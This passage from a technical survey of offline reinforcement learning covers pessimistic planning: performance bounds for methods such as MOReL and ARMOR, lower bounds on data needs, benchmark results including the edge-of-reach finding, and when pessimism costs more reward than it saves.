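$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}_{\pi}\,\ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

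Here $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and $C^{\dagger}_{\pi}$ measures coverage by how much larger a candidate model's squared error can be on the states $\pi$ visits than on the recorded ones. It is never larger than the ordinary coverage ratio and can be much smaller. For example, if every candidate model treats doses of 100 ml and 110 ml alike, records of one also cover the other.

The bound holds for all policies at once, so nobody has to know beforehand which ones the data cover. Suppose the best treatment policy has a coverage figure of 10,000 and a slightly worse one has a figure of 4. The guarantee is then 50 times tighter for the second policy, and the planner is sure to perform nearly as well as that policy even if the data contain little information about the best one.

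The number of candidate models matters less, because it enters through a logarithm. Going from a million candidates to a trillion roughly doubles the records needed. But if the designers assume no structure, a factor of about the number of states squared times the number of actions replaces the logarithm. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that factor is about ten million, and the coverage figure and the discount factor increase the records needed further.

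Uehara and Sun also give a Bayesian version that needs no explicit pessimism. It repeatedly samples a model that is likely given the data and improves the policy slightly in that model. The guarantee applies on average over environments drawn from the designers' prior beliefs, so the policy can still lose heavily in an environment they thought improbable.

### When the best policy enters unknown territory

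Kidambi and colleagues give a guarantee for MOReL, which sends every unknown state-action pair to a halting state with the worst possible reward. If the model is perfect on the known pairs and for the starting state, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

Rewards range from $-R$ to $R$, $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's error inside the simulation, and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. No policy can do better in this simulation than in reality, and the best policy does equally well in both until step $T$. From then on, its value in the simulation can be lower by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between earning $R$ and $-R$ forever. Discounting back to the start multiplies this difference by $\gamma^{T}$.

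With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the values of two policies can differ by at most 200. If the best policy enters unknown territory at once, the bound on the loss is the full 200. If it enters at step 100, the bound is about 73, and at step 500 it is about 1.3. The bound depends on the average of $\gamma^{T}$, not the average entry time $T$, so early entries contribute the most. If a policy enters immediately in half its runs and never in the rest, the bound is still 100.

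A bound based on visitation frequency would be much looser here because it counts every step spent in unknown states, while the version with $T$ counts only the first entry. If the policy enters an unknown state at step 100 and stays in unknown states, the visitation-based bound is 7,320, which is too large to be informative.

If the model's error on known pairs can be as large as $\alpha$ in total variation distance, the bound gains a term of $4\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the same example, an error of 0.001 adds about 40, and an error of 0.005 adds almost 200, which makes the guarantee empty. With a long horizon, the model must therefore be very accurate even where data are plentiful. An error in the estimated starting state adds a further term.

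Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the best policy's discounted visits that go to pairs missing from the data. For discount factors of at least 0.95 and small enough $\epsilon$, they construct an environment in which every policy learned from the data alone loses at least

$$\frac{R}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

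This lower bound matches the visitation form of MOReL's upper bound, $2R\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, up to a constant and the logarithm. The gap between them can still be large. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.002$, the unavoidable loss is about 1.1, while the upper bound is 40.

### Paying for the chance of a bad branch

A coverage ratio becomes infinite if a policy has even a tiny chance of taking an unrecorded action. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a paper from October 2026, replaces the ratio with the probability that this happens. The setting is a task of fixed length with a total return between 0 and 1. A learned model approximates a weighted average of many candidate environments. Let $\eta$ be the model's excess prediction error per episode, measured in bits, on episodes from the policy that produced the data. For every policy $\pi$ and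 every number $c\ge 1$,

$$\big|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big|\;\le\;q_{\pi}(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

$V(\pi)$ is the policy's value in the weighted average, and $\hat V(\pi)$ is its value in the learned model. A branch is the history so far together with the next action, and $q_{\pi}(c)$ is the probability that $\pi$ ever enters a branch that it visits more than $c$ times as often as the data-collecting policy does. If $\eta$ is 0.0001 and $c$ is 100, the second term is about 0.06, so a policy with a 2 per cent chance of entering a poorly covered branch has an error of at most 0.08, even if its coverage ratio is infinite.

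Neither term can be avoided. Suppose a policy takes an unrecorded action with probability $q$, and the action gives a reward of 1 but the model predicts 0. The model's prediction of the policy's expected reward is then wrong by exactly $q$, even though the model makes no error on the data.

Another of Suwandi's examples shows how badly a naive planner can fare. A program chooses a sequence of 20 actions, each with two options, and the data come from random choices. The model is right about every sequence except one, for which it predicts an average reward of 0.75 when the true average is 0.25. All the others yield 0.5. Since that one sequence turns up about once in a million episodes, the model's average error is less than a millionth of a bit. The naive planner picks it every time and so averages 0.25 less reward than it would get from any other sequence.

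Suwandi studies planners that treat the model as accurate, so the loss bound must include errors for both the chosen policy and the comparison policy. In Uehara and Sun's theorem, pessimism removes the chosen policy's error from the bound.

A version of the theorem also applies to an agent already in an unusual situation. If the data-collecting policy reaches a history with probability $p$, the model's expected error after it can be as large as $\eta/p$. If $\eta$ is 0.0001 bits per episode, for example, the expected error can be as large as 0.1 bits after a history that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. The theorem gives no guarantee for histories that never occur in the data.

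These results are hard to use as a test before deployment because $q_{\pi}(c)$ depends on the environment, and a finite dataset may not reveal it. They also concern the average over candidate environments. In one example, the learned policy loses 1 in one environment and gains 1 in another, so its average loss is zero.

### Staying above an existing policy

Hospitals and factories usually have a policy already, and its users want assurance that a new one will not be worse. Ordinary pessimism does not give this assurance if the data cover the existing policy badly. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called ARMOR that does. It scores each policy by its worst-case *advantage* over a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

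$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}_D}\;\big[V_m(\pi)-V_m(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Copying the reference gives an advantage of 0 in every environment, so the best score is at least 0. If the plausible set $\mathcal{M}_D$ contains the true environment, the chosen policy's true advantage is at least its score, so the policy is no worse than the reference, even if the data include none of the reference's behaviour. Earlier methods guaranteed this only when the reference was the policy that had collected the data.

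Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. In the recorded data, the agent always goes left, while the reference policy goes right. An ordinary pessimistic planner goes left because only that side has data. ARMOR goes right because the environments it considers include one where the right end has a high reward, and going left there would do worse than the reference policy.

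The same reasoning can preserve a bad reference policy. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes the shortcut. The shortcut might return 10, so switching to the corridor could lower the return by 4. Copying the reference has a worst-case advantage of 0, so ARMOR keeps using the shortcut and gets -20 if there is a staircase. That is no worse than the reference policy, as ARMOR guarantees, but an ordinary pessimistic planner would have taken the corridor and gotten 6.

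ARMOR's guarantee holds for any plausible set large enough to include the true environment, so designers can choose a larger set to be safe. If the set's size is well chosen, ARMOR can also compete with any policy that the data cover, provided the data also cover the reference policy. When the reference is the policy that collected the data, this second guarantee is almost the same as Uehara and Sun's.

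### When the guarantees fail

All these arguments depend on the planner's worst case being at least as bad as the truth. Suppose every candidate model of the unsurveyed wing assumes a flat floor, so the worst plausible payoff for the shortcut is 7. The pessimistic robot then prefers the shortcut to the corridor, meets the staircase and loses 26, just like the naive one. More records from the corridor would not correct the assumption. Even if the candidates include the true environment, an unlucky dataset can lead the planner to rule it out.

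A penalty method fails in the same way if its measure of uncertainty is too small somewhere. For a finite table of states, standard statistics give a valid measure based on the number of records. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to construct one for a neural network. Training on one state changes the network's output for others, so the number of records no longer bounds the error. The largest possible error is always a valid measure, but using it everywhere is blind pessimism again. MOReL's theorem also requires the model to be accurate on known pairs, and agreement among its four networks does not guarantee this.

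Methods that learn values without a model have a further problem, which can arise even with perfect coverage. Jiang and Xie recount a result from 1996 that repeated value updates can diverge even with unlimited data and a set of candidate functions that contains the right answer. Suppose there are two states with no rewards, and both lead to the second state. The true values are 0. The candidate functions assign $w$ to the first state and $2w$ to the second, so $w=0$ gives the right answer. The target of each update is $\gamma\times 2w$ for both states. No candidate gives both states the same non-zero value, so the update chooses the closest fit, which changes $w$ to $1.2\gamma w$ if both states are equally common in the data. With $\gamma=0.9$, $w$ grows by 8 per cent at every update. Unless it starts at 0, it is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates.

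Theorists rule this out with an assumption called *Bellman completeness*, which requires that updating any allowed function gives another allowed function. Adding candidate functions can break this assumption, though it can't break the usual requirement that the right answer be among the candidates. In the example, a program that could represent only zero would have been correct from the start. So a designer whose network fits badly can't rely on a larger one to help.

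### Problems that stay hard with good data

Several theorems show that a dataset can be too small for any method, pessimistic or not. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a tree-shaped environment where each action picks a branch and only the leaves give rewards. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 half the time, except one, which gives it slightly more often. With two actions and 30 steps, there are about a billion leaves, and finding the better one takes at least on the order of a billion records.

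The data collector may choose the best possible distribution, but must do so before knowing which leaf is better. The candidate value functions include the right one and satisfy completeness, so they don't cause the difficulty. Pessimism remains valid here, but it can't help find the better leaf, because a feasible dataset leaves nearly all the leaves equally uncertain. If an expert who knew the better leaf had supplied the data, covering the expert's policy would have been enough. Chen and Jiang conclude that good coverage depends on the environment as well as on the data.

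*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) proves that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even without noise. The value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and every record reveals the exact reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. In ordinary regression, $d$ well-chosen measurements would determine the weights. Here, some problems need about $(1/(1-\gamma))^{d}$ records, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, even when the learner gets the best data that could be chosen in advance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten features, that is about $10^{20}$ records.

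The cause is bootstrapping, since a record shows only how a state's value relates to the value of the next state. Suppose one state has the value $0.99w$, the next has the value $w$, and the reward between them is 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the record gives the equation $0.99w = 0 + 0.99w$, which is true for every $w$. In Zanette's environments, the informative records lie in a region too small for a fixed dataset to hit. In some of these environments, a learner that can choose each trial after seeing the last one finds the region easily.

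No dataset can cover every policy well in Zanette's environments, so poor coverage could still explain the difficulty. Chen and Jiang had conjectured that value-based methods can fail even when the data cover every policy and the candidates include the right value function. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). Their environments have two actions, two candidate value functions and a coverage ratio of at most 16 for every policy. Any method still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For $10^{18}$ states, that is at least a million records times some constant.

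The dataset includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. The learner can't discard these unreachable states, because each would be reachable in some other environment the learner has to consider. A second theorem shows that the difficulty persists even when all the records come from real policies. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the planning horizon.

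This does not contradict Uehara and Sun, whose planner starts with a set of candidate *models* that includes the true one. Chen and Jiang had proved that such a set and good coverage are enough to learn from a number of records that grows with the logarithm of the set's size. The set of environments in the later construction must therefore be so large that even its logarithm is huge. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that including the true model is usually a stronger requirement than including the true value function. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), earlier methods had relaxed the requirements on either the data or the candidate functions, but not both.

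## Do experiments show that pessimism fixes the failure?

In the experiments that introduced them, pessimistic learners usually beat naive ones. The first results, from 2020, fitted the theory well. Later experiments mostly confirmed the scores but cast doubt on the usual explanation for them.

### A grid and four simple games

Buckman and colleagues built a grid of 64 cells with four moves in each. They drew the average reward of every move at random, and the agent moved in a random direction a fifth of the time. They compared four learners. The first imitated the recorded moves, and the second planned naively. The third subtracted a penalty that shrank as the number of records grew, and the fourth penalised any policy that differed from the one that generated the data.

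In the first test, each learner received 2,000 recorded moves, and the researchers varied the policy that produced those moves from random to optimal. Naive planning did well on random data and poorly on optimal data, while imitation did the opposite. The learner with the count-based penalty did best overall, as the theory had predicted.

Optimal data hurt the naive planner because they leave most moves unrecorded. A policy that always makes the same move in a given cell covers at most 64 of the 256 combinations of cell and move. The researchers filled in the rest with random rewards between 0 and 1. These guesses were too low on average, since the true rewards averaged 0.75, but they could still mislead a planner that picks the highest value, because it had three guesses to choose from in each cell. If only immediate reward counted, the highest guess would beat the true reward of the best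 move in about a fifth of the cells.

In the second test, the dataset grew from a single move to 200,000. With enough data, naive planning and planning with the count-based penalty both approached the best policy. The learner that penalised differences from the recorded policy did not, because its penalty stays the same as the dataset grows.

Buckman and colleagues also tested learners on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari video games, and gave each learner 500,000 recorded moves. Record counts don't give a valid penalty for a neural network, so the only pessimistic learner they tested here was the one that penalised differences from the recorded policy. It learned a good policy from random play, copied near-optimal play correctly, and in many cases beat both naive planning and imitation.

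Freeway was the exception. The pessimistic learner did about as well as imitation there, while naive planning was nearly optimal on data of intermediate quality. A strong enough penalty makes this kind of learner purely imitate the data. The researchers tuned the penalty only on another game, Breakout, so it may have been too strong for Freeway.

The MinAtar results are averages of only three runs, and scores swung widely from one update to the next. Many learners did well early on and then collapsed. Buckman and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the length of training in advance, so that researchers can't stop when scores happen to be high. They also needed about 250,000 training steps per update to avoid divergence, while earlier studies typically used fewer than 10,000.

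### Simulated walking robots

Also in 2020, Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL, the method with a halting state, on four simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Each robot had five datasets of a million recorded steps each. One dataset came from a partly trained policy, and the other four mixed that policy with noisy and random behaviour. MOReL had the highest average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the next best method did on 5. The comparison slightly favoured the older methods, because their settings were tuned separately for each random seed.

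| Robot | Policy behind the data (approximate) | MOReL | Best earlier method | MOReL, trained on random behaviour instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,642 | 2,774 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,000 | 6,028 | 6,209 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,709 | 2,907 | 1,290 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 3,663 | 2,839 | 1,001 |

The first three columns of scores are for the dataset from the partly trained policy. MOReL improved greatly on that policy for every robot, so it did more than imitate it. The result still depended heavily on the data, since Ant's score fell by almost three quarters when the same number of steps came from a random policy (last column).

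Kidambi and colleagues then removed the halting state and planned naively in the learned model. At first, the naive planner's scores were comparable to those of two earlier offline methods, BCQ and BEAR. But after a few hundred updates, its performance dropped quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. MOReL's performance kept improving almost steadily.

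The naive planner's best policy was respectable, but an offline designer would have had trouble finding it because the decline appeared only in the true environment, which the learner never interacts with during training. With MOReL, a policy's score in the pessimistic simulation stayed close to its true score, so designers could have relied on the simulated score in these tests.

### Switching the adversary off

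RAMBO, which trains the model to act against the policy, allowed a cleaner test because Rigter and colleagues could switch off the pessimism and change nothing else. A toy problem illustrates the intended effect. The data contained only actions between -0.3 and 0.3, and larger actions gave better results within that range. A naive planner extended the trend and chose an action of about 1, while RAMBO chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

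RAMBO's main test, in 2022, used D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The 12 locomotion datasets cover three robots, with records from random, half-trained and expert policies in various mixtures. RAMBO's scores on these datasets added up to 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversarial training. MOReL's total was 773.0, and MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, scored 413.4.

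However, the 826.2 total includes some results obtained without pessimism. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues reported whichever of their three settings scored best in the true environment, and the setting without adversarial training was best on 4 of the 12. The 132-point gap therefore comes from the other eight datasets, with 45 of those points from a single Hopper dataset. On one Walker2D dataset, with simulated runs of the same length, the score was 85.0 without the adversary and 62.1 with it.

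When the researchers chose the settings without testing in the true environment, the total fell to 785.5, still slightly above MOReL's. But on the three datasets that mixed half-trained and expert behaviour, most of the other methods did better than RAMBO. For Hopper, simply imitating such a dataset scored 111.9, while RAMBO scored 83.3.

Pessimism helped much less in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. RAMBO's total score over six datasets was 67.0, compared with 45.8 without the adversary. MOPO and MOReL scored 0 on all six, while IQL, which learns values without a model, scored a total of 378.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that planners with learned models may be too aggressive and run into walls.

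### Replacing the learned model with a perfect one

If model errors cause the failure, it should shrink as the model improves and disappear when the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so penalties for model uncertainty fall to zero. The paper took its reference scores from MOBILE, then the best-scoring method of this kind.

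| Dataset | MOBILE with the learned model | MOBILE with the true model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
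| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

Better information made the results much worse on most datasets. With their penalties at zero, MOPO and similar methods reduce to the same procedure, so the results in the last column apply to them too. The only important difference then left between the procedure and ordinary trial and error is that it simulates short runs, often of one to five steps, from recorded states, while an ordinary learner experiences whole episodes. The designers of these methods kept the runs short to stop model errors from accumulating.

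### States at the edge of reach

Suppose the delivery robot's records cover the first 10 metres of a corridor, and each simulated run lasts three steps of one metre. A run that starts at the 10-metre mark can end at 13 metres. No run can reach 13 metres before its last step, so no simulated step *starts* there.

Bootstrapping uses the value at 13 metres to update the value at 12 metres. But the program updates a state's value only from steps that start in that state, so it never corrects the value at 13 metres. If the true value there is 5 and the network returns 100, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the error of 95 adds about 86 to the estimate at 12 metres and about 77 to the estimate at 11 metres. In general, an error of $\epsilon$ at the end of a run of $k$ steps adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$.

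Sims and colleagues call such places *edge-of-reach* states. Some policy can reach them on the last step of a run, but none can reach them earlier. Simulating more runs of the same length does not help, and neither does a perfect model, because the missing information is the value of these states, not how actions lead from one state to another.

The error can also compound, because one network produces all the values. If training raises the estimate at 12 metres, the estimate at 13 metres may rise too, and both can then grow without limit, as in Jiang and Xie's two-state example. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards the edge because the highest estimates are there.

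### Evidence for the new explanation

The rewards in the simulations are strong evidence that this was happening. Without a penalty, the estimated values in the D4RL tests grew past $10^{10}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned model could have caused this by predicting false rewards only if those rewards were about $10^{8}$ per step. Sims and colleagues found that the rewards in the simulated runs were below 10 and no higher than the true ones. On one HalfCheetah dataset they averaged 4.89 in the model and 5.01 in reality, and even a reward of 5 per step forever is worth only 500.

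The researchers also reproduced the failure in a simple world where a point moves around a plane. Runs started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, instead of the 30 in a full episode. The learner had the true model throughout. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training, but then the policy began to move towards places it had not tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards. The learner succeeded when the researchers supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which were only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

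Their practical remedy, called RAVL, is itself a form of pessimism. It trains a group of value networks, usually ten, and updates each one towards the lowest estimate in the group:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Like the models in MOReL's ensemble, RAVL's networks disagree most where they lack training, so their lowest estimate is most cautious at the edge. An extra term in training keeps the networks from becoming too similar. With the true model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine reported datasets, although the researchers had retuned one setting for this test. With learned models, RAVL totalled about 927 over the 12 locomotion datasets, close to MOBILE's total of about 960, even though RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty.

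### What this changes about the earlier results

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where a model's uncertainty tends to be higher, so a penalty on uncertain predictions also lowers the value of those states. This is plausible, but the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was moderate, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets.

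For methods with short runs, a better score with pessimism is therefore weak evidence that errors in the learned model were harming the policy. RAMBO used runs of two or five steps, so its adversary may also have helped by lowering the values of states that appear only at the end of a run. MOReL's simulated runs can last hundreds of steps, which leaves fewer such states, so model errors remain a likely reason for the decline of its naive counterpart.

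Model errors clearly matter in some tasks. In DreamerV3 experiments by Chen, Shi and colleagues, a better model sometimes removed most of the offline learners' disadvantage. Sims and colleagues themselves kept a penalty for model uncertainty in tests with camera images because it improved RAVL's results. They note that learned models are unusually accurate on the main D4RL tasks, and they expect both problems to occur together elsewhere.

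The basic argument for pessimism also holds, since the failure still came from relying on high estimates where there was no data. But a state can now be poorly visited in two ways. It may be missing from the records, so the model has to extrapolate what happens there, or it may be missing from the starting points of the simulated steps, so the value network has to extrapolate its value. A penalty on the model's predictions addresses the first problem directly and the second only indirectly.

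Designers cannot simply simulate longer runs, because model errors then have more time to build up. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the trade-off between these errors and bias in the value estimates. In a task of 1,000 steps, runs of five steps chain together 200 value estimates, each of which can add a bias, while runs of 100 steps need only ten. But if the model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error at each step, 63 per cent of 100-step runs contain at least one. Ni and colleagues use long runs and stop each one when the model becomes too uncertain. They point out that RAVL corrects the values at the end of short runs but keeps the runs short.

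Leaving out the value at the end of a run causes a different problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps. In its example, episodes last three steps longer than that limit, and most of the records show actions with immediate rewards. The learner chooses those actions because it doesn't count later rewards. Pessimism does not help, because the planner is optimizing the wrong objective even where it has plenty of data.

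### Sensible behaviour from wrong rewards

Another finding raises doubts about what high benchmark scores measure. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on datasets with false rewards. The false rewards were either all zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. A learner that maximised such rewards by trial and error would usually fail at the real task.

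Many of the pessimistic learners succeeded. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on false rewards did much better than both the policy that collected the data and a policy that imitated it. In a few cases they beat policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged that.

The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. Suppose the delivery robot's records contain complete trips through the corridor, and trips into another wing that stop after two steps because the robot fell. If every reward is zero, the corridor has a value of zero. The other wing leads to a state with no further records, and a pessimistic planner gives that state a very low value. The planner picks the corridor, even though the rewards contain no information about where to go.

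Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the false reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for pairs outside the data and 0 for all others. The learner then looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0$$

The constraint rules out any policy that ever leaves the data. If all the remaining policies are good, the reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues call a dataset with roughly this property *positively biased*. Hopper's datasets often have this property because a recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from the better policies. When the researchers trained on false rewards, they removed the markers for these endings so that the learner would not treat a fall as a normal way to finish.

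Staying near the data in this sense requires planning ahead. In a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, recordings that touched lava ended early. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reached the key with all three kinds of false reward, while a policy that imitated the recorded moves failed. Each imitated move appeared in the data, but a series of them could still lead outside it.

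The effect disappears when the data allow many ways to survive. If the delivery robot's records also show it circling in the lobby for hours, then circling also has a value of 0, and a planner with zero rewards has no reason to deliver anything. Learners with false rewards generally did worse on the medium-replay datasets of Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies. All HalfCheetah recordings are 1,000 steps long, and on most of those datasets false rewards gave results no better than imitation. The results also depended on the method, and CQL, a popular algorithm that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, failed almost completely on Walker2d with false rewards.

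Li and colleagues found a similar effect on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each task had 10 recordings of a scripted policy and 100 of a noisy version of it. The two methods with the strongest theoretical guarantees of pessimism generally matched or beat imitation, even when trained on false rewards. But in many of these tasks, imitation beat offline learners trained on the true rewards.

These results support the claim that pessimism keeps a policy close to its data. They also mean that a high score may be weak evidence that a method plans well, since the dataset may already rule out most of the bad policies. Li and colleagues recommend training every method on false rewards as well, so researchers can see how much of a score depends on the reward. They also warn that a pessimistic learner may behave badly even with the correct reward if the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the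 user wants.

### Unseen regions that nobody made hostile

None of these benchmarks tests the worst case directly. Each dataset in D4RL, for example, comes with a single true simulator. The same laws of motion apply inside and outside the recorded region, and nobody has placed a hazard like a staircase outside it. In Buckman and colleagues' grid, the unrecorded moves were even better on average than the guesses that replaced them.

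Losses in these simulators are also limited. When the robot falls in Hopper, the episode ends and it loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards, but nothing in the task resembles the death of a patient. The tests could also easily miss rare disasters. Rigter and colleagues' scores for each dataset come from 500 test episodes. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes would not occur in about 60 per cent of such tests, and one occurrence would hardly change the average.

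The benchmarks may therefore underestimate both how much pessimism protects a policy when the unseen region is dangerous and how much reward pessimism sacrifices when the best rewards lie there. Shazman and colleagues came closer to testing a hostile environment with their icy grid, but they specified for the planner in advance which states were uncertain.

A more direct test would keep one dataset fixed and build several simulators that agree with it wherever it has records. Outside the data, one simulator might have a hidden hazard and another a large reward. Researchers would train each learner once on the dataset, then run its policy in every simulator. A learner that is pessimistic enough should score about the same in all of them, while a naive learner's score would vary with the simulator.

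## When does pessimism cost more than it saves?

A fully pessimistic planner sends the delivery robot through the corridor whether the chance that the shortcut is safe is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. To see how much reward this gives up, suppose the shortcut gives a reward of 10 with probability $p$ and -20 otherwise, while the corridor gives 6 as before.

For a single trip, the earlier calculation still applies, and the shortcut is better on average only if $p$ is above about 0.87.

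Suppose the robot has 100 trips to make and a fall spoils only the trip on which it happens. The robot can try the shortcut once. If the wing is safe, it keeps using the shortcut and collects 1,000 in total. If not, it returns to the corridor and collects -20 + 99 × 6 = 574. If it always stayed in the corridor, it would collect 600. Trying the shortcut is better on average if $p$ is above about 0.06. A planner that never tries the shortcut gives up a possible gain of 400 to avoid a possible loss of 26.

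If a fall destroys the robot, the bad case pays -20 in total, and $p$ must be above about 0.61.

| Number of trips | Smallest $p$ if a fall spoils one trip | Smallest $p$ if a fall ends all later trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

One trial can improve every later trip, so the longer the robot will work, the more it loses by being pessimistic. But when failure is permanent, a robot with more trips ahead also loses more if it fails, and the threshold never falls below 0.6.

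Whether a failure is permanent depends partly on whether the designers count results for each robot or for the whole fleet. Suppose 100 robots have 100 trips each, and one tests the shortcut while the others wait for the result. Even if a fall destroys that robot, the test is worthwhile on average once $p$ is above about 0.015, because the other 99 robots benefit from the result. Few hospitals would accept the same reasoning as grounds for risking one patient's life to help others.

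### Planning for the average and adapting

The main alternative to pessimism gives each plausible environment a probability and maximises the average value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P(m\mid D)}\big[V_m(\pi)\big]$$

The probabilities $P(m\mid D)$ are called the posterior. They combine what the designers believed beforehand with the evidence in the dataset $D$.

If the robot's policy has no memory of the first trip, it must treat all 100 trips alike, so the shortcut is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.87, the same threshold as for a single trip. With memory, the robot can try the shortcut and use the result to choose later routes, which lowers the threshold to 0.06.

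Ni and colleagues tested this by giving each learner 100 plays on their two slot machines. The first machine pays out half the time, and only it appears in the dataset. A pessimistic learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the first machine. The average-case learner briefly tried the second machine and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic learner when the second machine was worse, and clearly more when it was better. Compared with playing the first machine, ten plays of a machine that never pays out lose an average of five payouts, while 100 plays of one that pays out 90 per cent of the time gain an average of 40.

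NEUBAY, an algorithm for larger tasks, uses 100 learned models as a rough posterior. Each simulated run uses one model throughout, so the policy can learn to identify which environment it is in. The run stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

NEUBAY has no penalty to hold down inflated value estimates, so it relies on long runs, which discount the estimate for the last state more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in that estimate keeps 95 per cent of its size over five steps, but only 8 per cent over 256. In 21 of the 23 tasks that could last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs by setting a stricter limit on disagreement, scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets and the estimated values were far too high.

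### Where the average-case method wins and loses

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with earlier methods, most of them pessimistic, on 33 datasets. NEUBAY had the best average score so far on seven of them, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. The results depended strongly on the data.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random behaviour | 11 | 5 |
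| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In AntMaze, a maze task that gives a reward only at the goal, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best earlier method that used a learned model.

Comparing different algorithms mixes the effect of pessimism with the effects of many other design choices, so Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY itself and removed the policy's memory in a separate test. The averages below leave out three Adroit datasets, in which a robot hand handles objects, and two AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored about zero. NeoRL uses the same simulated robots as the locomotion tasks, but its data have narrower coverage.

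| Benchmark | NEUBAY | With a small penalty (0.2) | With a large penalty (5) | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

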